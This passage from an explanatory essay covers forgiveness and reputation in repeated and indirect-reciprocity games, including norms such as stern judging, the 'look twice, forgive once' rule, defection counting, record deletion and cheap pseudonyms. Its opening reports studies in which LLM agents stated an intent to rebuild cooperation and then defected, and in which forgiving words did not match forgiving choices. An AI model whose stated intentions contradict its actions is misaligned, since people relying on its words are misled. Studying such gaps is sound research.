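Researchers have begun to measure language models on the same traits. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 established strategies and described them as nice, quick to retaliate and generous. They measured forgiveness as the share of an opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation, which is close to q and does not separate leniency from forgiveness. They compared the models with only ten people, and the article is inconsistent about whether people or models adapted faster when the opponent changed strategy. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), other researchers found that language models mostly used TFT or unconditional cooperation, and that their cooperation rates hardly depended on the continuation probability or the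 reward. The Harvard participants, by contrast, became much more lenient when the benefit rose. Labels such as TFT may fit models only loosely. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), models departed from the nearest standard strategy in 7 to 21 percent of rounds, with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano at about 21 percent.

Messages can make models more forgiving in noisy games. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation after 9 percent of mutual defections without communication and 22 percent with it. The paper's explanation is that a message about an agent's next move helps the partner tell an accident from exploitation. This depends on reliable messages, but agents in *From Apology to Action* (2026) frequently expressed a wish to rebuild cooperation and then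 defected. Some had described the defecting option in cooperative terms, so they may have misread the payoffs rather than tried to deceive.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, also found a mismatch between forgiving words and forgiving choices. They altered the internal activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, to push it towards forgiveness. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the resulting answers as more forgiving, but Qwen's choices became less forgiving in a game about trusting someone who had broken trust before. It recommended sending a cautious sum of about $30 as a step towards rebuilding confidence. They tested only this model, in games without real repetition. Small open models are also doubtful substitutes for people in repeated games. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five of them, including Qwen 2.5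 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, played 100 rounds, and none matched the human cooperation rate. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

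## How many past defections should a reputation survive?

All the Harvard participants knew about a partner was what had happened in their own match. In many dealings with strangers, though, people know how the stranger has treated others. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) write in *A model of local and global reciprocity* that we tend to treat friends according to what we have seen them do, and strangers according to their public reputation.

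In the second kind of cooperation, called indirect reciprocity, Ann helps Bob because he helped Carol, even if Ann and Bob will never meet again. In the usual model, players meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, decides whether to give up c so that the other, the recipient, gains b. Onlookers then judge the donor good or bad. Players called discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones. The onlookers have to decide how much bad conduct to overlook, and for how long.

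### The justified defector

Scoring, the simplest way to judge donors, gives a good reputation to those who help and a bad one to those who refuse. This harms the discriminators who enforce it, because they get a bad reputation when they refuse to help a bad recipient.

Even rare errors do a lot of damage. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) uses b = 5 and c = 1, with 2 percent of attempts to help failing and onlookers misjudging 2 percent of the acts they see. Its equations imply that if everyone is a discriminator who judges others by a single act, only about 34 percent of players have a good reputation at any time, because each refusal to help creates another bad reputation. In that population, someone who helps everybody has a good reputation 96 percent of the time. Counting one turn as donor and one as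 recipient, this player earns about 3.7 points a round, while a discriminator earns 1.3. Unconditional cooperators therefore spread, and constant defectors can then spread too, as in a tit-for-tat (TFT) population.

One remedy is *generous scoring*, which also follows from the analysis in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*. Under this rule, a donor who refuses to help still receives a good reputation with probability 1 − c/b. This is also the upper limit on forgiveness between two players, and as with an equalizer, it leaves the donor indifferent between helping and refusing. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, object to scoring rules in general because the recipient's reputation has no effect on the donor's future, so a donor can have no positive reason to help recipients with good reputations and refuse those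 with bad ones.

The other remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. Four common norms are the same in how they assess conduct towards recipients with good reputations, but differ in how they assess conduct towards those with bad ones.

| Norm | Helping a good player | Refusing a good player | Helping a bad player | Refusing a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
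| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Simple standing roughly extends the idea behind contrite tit-for-tat from a pair of players to a whole community. Stern judging is harsher because onlookers also condemn those who help a bad player, but a single correct act restores a good reputation. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that this norm emerged in their simulations of competing groups. It is also one of the "leading eight", the norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had found to keep cooperation stable after searching all norms that consider the donor's act and the reputations of both players.

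### When onlookers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. If people form their own opinions, a single mistake can spread. Suppose everyone uses stern judging and Bob misreads Carol's help to someone as a refusal. He now thinks she is bad and refuses to help her next time, which he considers justified. Ann, who saw Carol's act correctly, thinks Bob is bad for refusing a good player. If Dan then helps Carol, Bob thinks Dan is bad too. One misreading has led to disagreements about Bob and Dan, and each can lead to more.

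In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) simulated 90 players. A third used L1 (one of the leading eight strategies), a third always cooperated, and a third always defected. With no errors, L1 players thought well of each other and badly of every defector. When onlookers misread 5 percent of acts, L1 players thought badly of each other 11.6 percent of the time, more than twice the error rate.

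### Generous judges and generous donors

When two players use generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), they forgive each other to stop one error from causing more. Schmid and colleagues tested whether forgiveness could do the same for reputations, and they distinguished two kinds of forgiveness that are the same when there are only two players. A generous judge has a small probability of considering someone good whom they would normally consider bad. A generous donor has a small probability of helping someone they would normally refuse, without changing their opinion of that person. The table shows how a 5 percent probability affected L1 players' opinions.

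| Condition | L1 players consider each other bad | L1 players consider defectors good |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Generous judging, no errors | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Errors and generous judging | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Errors and generous donors | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judging made L1 players think worse of each other, the opposite of its purpose. If Ann privately decides that Dan, a defector, is good, and Bob then refuses to help Dan, Ann sees Bob refusing a good player and lowers her opinion of him. Her pardon creates a new disagreement, much as an error would. A generous donor, by contrast, helps Dan publicly, and nobody has to change their mind about him.

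Helping a defector still benefits the defector, so Schmid and colleagues let 50 players imitate successful norms, choosing between L1, always cooperating and always defecting, with b five times c. Without generosity, the population used L1 30 percent of the time and always defected 66 percent of the time. Moderately generous judging raised the share of always defecting to 79 percent, and generous donors raised it to 67 percent.

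Of the eight norms, only L7 did better with generosity. Its share rose from 24 to 27 percent when donors were generous, and the best probability of generosity was about 8 percent. L2 was the only norm whose share exceeded 50 percent, and it did best without generosity. Five norms failed to evolve however generous players were.

Schmid and colleagues explain why generosity works for GTFT but not here. Both kinds of generosity mean giving up c, but a GTFT player's partner always values being forgiven, whereas a donor who helps a player others think is bad may lose their own good reputation. The test was also harsh, because players could not talk to each other and pardoned a stranger for refusing to help a good player as readily as for helping a bad one. The researchers regard fully private opinions as an extreme case, since gossip settles many disagreements.

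### Look twice, forgive once

Forgiveness need not be random. Michel-Mata and colleagues let each onlooker see several acts by the same donor before forming an opinion. An onlooker's rule sets how many acts to look at and what share of them must be good. Under "look twice, forgive once", an onlooker looks at two acts and thinks well of the donor if at least one was good.

The population is very large, and everyone plays a single donation game with everyone else, then privately updates their opinions of the others. Players copy strategies that earn more. With the values given earlier (b = 5, c = 1 and 2 percent errors of each kind), the difference between the rules is dramatic under scoring:

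- If onlookers look once, about 34 percent of discriminators have a good reputation.
- If they look twice and require both acts to be good, almost none do, because two looks give twice as many chances to see something bad.
- If they look twice and forgive once, 99.8 percent do.

The article reports a cooperation rate of more than 99.8 percent for the last case. This figure must refer to what players intend, since one in fifty attempts to help fails.

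The second look succeeds where Schmid's random pardons fail because it adds new evidence. Suppose an onlooker has seen one bad act. The other act will look good 96 percent of the time if the donor always tries to help, but only 2 percent of the time if the donor always defects. A random pardon is equally likely for both donors. The two studies also differ in error rates and population sizes, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference in what triggers a pardon seems the most important.

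The rule also works under stern judging with private opinions, where judging by a single act leads to constant defection. Two onlookers who disagree about one of a donor's acts may still agree about the donor. But a few players who use the rule cannot invade a population of defectors, because some defectors get good reputations by mistake and receive help. Cooperation lasts once it is common, but this model does not explain how it starts. Even when part of the population used scoring and part used stern judging, cooperation exceeded 97.5 percent wherever discriminators took over.

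The rule is only weakly protected against unconditional cooperators. By the same equations, in a population that looks twice and forgives once under scoring, an unconditional cooperator earns only about 0.001 points a round less than the residents, a difference that chance could easily outweigh in a small population. Players can also exploit a known allowance, much as they can exploit a grace period. A player who ignores reputations and refuses one recipient in ten at random earns about 3.93 points a round, while the residents earn 3.91, because two observed acts are rarely both refusals. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that such players can invade, but that a mixed population, in which a minority of onlookers require both acts to be good, can resist them.

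When players could choose how many past acts to look at, at no cost, they usually evolved to look at the smallest number available above one. Players who look at more acts judge each other accurately, but they are also more ready to think well of players who look at fewer, who can then occasionally refuse help without harming their reputation. Looking at more acts became worthwhile only when errors were very frequent or b was much larger than c. Players also became more tolerant in those conditions, and stricter when c was large relative to b.

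In an interview with Templeton Ideas, the biologist Joshua Plotkin, who led part of this work, described the rule as forgiving once and then starting over, without remembering earlier acts. He acknowledged that the model treats all transgressions as equally serious, which limits how far it applies to real scandals.

### Counting defections

Records can also last a lifetime. Clark and colleagues studied a large population in which each player carries a count of their own defections. When two players meet, they see only each other's counts. Under a rule called GrimK, both cooperate if both counts are below K, and otherwise both defect. A player who reaches K never regains a good record. With probability ε, the system records cooperation as a defection. Players leave at random, and newcomers with a count of zero replace them.

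One of their examples shows why K has to be more than one. Players stay for five meetings on average, and the system misrecords 2 percent of cooperative acts. With K = 1, only 25 percent of players have a good record. Errors alone would spoil far fewer records, but players must defect against anyone with a bad record, and those defections go on their own records. With K = 2, nearly 99 percent have a good record if everyone starts with a clean one. If everyone starts with a bad record, the share with a good record rises only to 65 percent.

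The longer players live, the more tolerance they need. For any fixed limit K on past defections, almost everyone in a population of very long-lived players ends up with a bad record, because errors keep accumulating. But too much tolerance fails for the same reason a grace period does. A player with a clean record could defect freely until their count came near K.

Whether a suitable K exists depends on the payoffs. The record does not show whether a defection was justified, so one more defection harms a player's future equally whether the partner was good or bad. Yet the rule requires players to cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Both can be worthwhile only if defecting gains more against a partner who defects than against one who cooperates. Economists call this condition strategic complementarity. They illustrate it with animals that mob a predator, where joining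 in is much less dangerous if others do too.

To state the condition, take the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, R − P, as the unit. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, (T − R)/(R − P), and l the gain from defecting against a defector, (P − S)/(R − P). When players live long and errors are rare, GrimK can sustain cooperation if

**g < l/(1 + l)**

and the largest possible share of players with good records is l/(1 + l). Two short arguments produce these limits. Let m be the share of players with good records.

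The upper limit on m comes from a player who is one defection away from K and meets a bad partner. The rule requires the player to defect, which ruins the player's record. Cooperating would lose l but save the record, which is worth 1 point for each good partner the player meets before the next bad one, or m/(1 − m) on average. The player follows the rule only if l is greater than m/(1 − m), which means m must be below l/(1 + l).

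The lower limit comes from newcomers, who can expect m points from their first meeting but an average of only m² over a lifetime. The first defection on a newcomer's record can therefore lower their future payoffs by at most m. If g were larger than m, newcomers would cheat.

| Payoffs | g | l | Largest share with good records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 8 and c = 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | None |
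| Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| An example with strong complementarity | 0.5 | 2.5 | 71% |

In the donation game, defecting always gains c, so g and l are equal and nobody has a strict reason to treat good and bad partners differently. Most work on indirect reciprocity therefore uses a borderline case. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and counting defections cannot support cooperation. Clark and colleagues require strict incentives because an equilibrium based on indifference can collapse after any small change in the payoffs. Someone who accepts indifference, as in generous scoring, will find Clark and colleagues' conclusion too pessimistic.

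*Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) explains how defections "snowball". To deter a gain of g, a defection must replace about g future meetings of mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Each of these meetings also adds a defection to the partner's record, which replaces another g meetings, and so on. If g is 1 or more, the process never dies out. The paper's remedy is to create a middle group of players whose defection counts have passed a first threshold. They must cooperate with everybody, even those who defect against them, and they lose their standing for good only at a second threshold. This requirement punishes the middle group without adding to anyone's record, and it can make nearly full cooperation possible when l is greater than g(1 + g).

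A slightly richer record, which also includes what each partner did, solves more of the problem in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021). Defections against defectors can then be told apart from defections against cooperators, and cooperation no longer depends on complementarity. Players with bad records can even regain good standing. The economists compare this with online marketplaces. eBay buyers cannot look up how a seller's earlier partners behaved, but Airbnb users can read what their partners wrote about others.

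### Wiping the slate

Counting tolerates some defections but never removes one from the record. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, found that deleting old entries is not a good alternative when errors spoil records, at least in their model. Each player lives for two periods, meeting one old partner when young and one young partner when old. Some players are honest and cooperate with anyone who has no stigma, a public mark for having defected against a cooperator. The rest are self-interested. They always defect when old, and when young they cooperate only to avoid the stigma.

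Li and Lukyanov then let the community forget each stigma with some probability, and proved that this never raises cooperation. For example, suppose mutual cooperation earns 1, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5, and 40 percent of players are honest. By their formulas, about 17 percent of self-interested young players cooperate if the community never forgets, 6 percent if it forgets one stigma in ten, and none if it forgets one in six.

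In this model, however, clearing a player's record cannot correct a mistake, because the record is always accurate and only players who deliberately cheated a cooperator receive a stigma. It also cannot restore cooperation, because a cleared player has only one meeting left and will defect in it. The result is a good argument against pardoning the guilty at random, but it does not apply to records that contain mistakes.

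A model of collective projects also favours strictness. *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) models 3,600 players on a grid who choose whether to contribute to a common pool in each of the small groups around them. Contributing raises a player's reputation by one point, up to 20, and not contributing lowers it by one. If a group's average reputation is below a threshold, an outside institution fines its defectors. Tolerance here means that groups above the threshold escape punishment. Players imitate neighbours based on both payoff and reputation.

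Players contributed more when the threshold was higher and fewer groups escaped a fine. When the pool multiplied contributions by 2.5, cooperation died out without fines but survived with a fine of a quarter of a contribution. Here too, players make no mistakes, and fining them doesn't reduce the other players' payoffs. Tolerance therefore has no benefit under those assumptions, whereas in the models of pairs every punishment also hurts the punisher.

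Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, studied a form of clearing in which errors occur. Onlookers sometimes update the recipient's reputation instead of the donor's. Under what Glaubitz and Fu call forgiving norms, a bad player becomes good again once a good player has refused to help them. Unforgiving norms require the bad player to help someone first. Forgiving norms produce more cooperation because they repair mistakes faster, but they also restore a constant defector's good reputation after each refusal. If half of all updates concern the recipient, the defector is good half the time and earns b/2, so cooperation is safe only when b is more than twice c. Under unforgiving norms, b needs to be only slightly more than c. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which also resumes cooperation after a punishment without any amends, likewise fails unless b is more than twice c.

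Clearing records is much more dangerous to cooperation when players clear their own. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, considers players who can delete any entry from their own records, as a firm might by persuading a customer to withdraw a bad review. A player can always defect, delete the entry and keep their previous record, so their prospects never get worse. They therefore cooperate only if doing so improves their prospects enough to make up for the sacrifice. Prospects can improve only so far, so each player cooperates a limited number of times. If players live long enough, this is a negligible part of their lives and cooperation almost disappears.

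Communities that forgive can also sustain more cooperation than those that ostracise defectors for ever, because players want to hide past defections. For this, Pei cites work by Ali and Miller (2016) on players who choose whether to tell their current partner what earlier partners did.

### Newcomers

A player who cannot delete an entry may still be able to abandon the whole record and start again under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem, which is common on the internet, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. If people trust anyone with a blank record, a cheat can defect, change names and be trusted again. Friedman and Resnick found that considerable cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while. They also proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. The loss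 from distrusting honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as players can change names freely.

Cooperating with someone who has a blank record amounts to forgiving whatever that person did under a previous name, so the limit on forgiveness between two players also limits how often established players can cooperate with newcomers. If both players act in each meeting, with b = 8, c = 2 and δ = 7/8, that limit is 71 percent of the time. If players stay for eight meetings on average, one player in eight is new, so refusing newcomers the other 29 percent of the time prevents about one act of cooperation in 28. Refusing every newcomer once would prevent one in eight.

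Dues deter defection only if players must give up their whole record to escape a bad entry. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a player who takes a new name loses the good entries along with the bad and has to pay dues again. In Pei's model, an established player can delete a single defection and keep the rest of the record, so dues don't deter them. Treating new accounts warily can therefore still protect cooperation on a site that lets people open new accounts, but not on one that lets them remove individual reviews.

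Seminar slides on the paper, *Cheap Pseudonyms*, list two ways to avoid dues: charging for names and getting people to commit to a single one. In the example above, a fee of about 2.3 points for each new name would deter a cheat even if everyone trusted newcomers completely. The fee is transferred to whoever issues the names, whereas refusing a newcomer deprives them of 8 points to save someone else 2.
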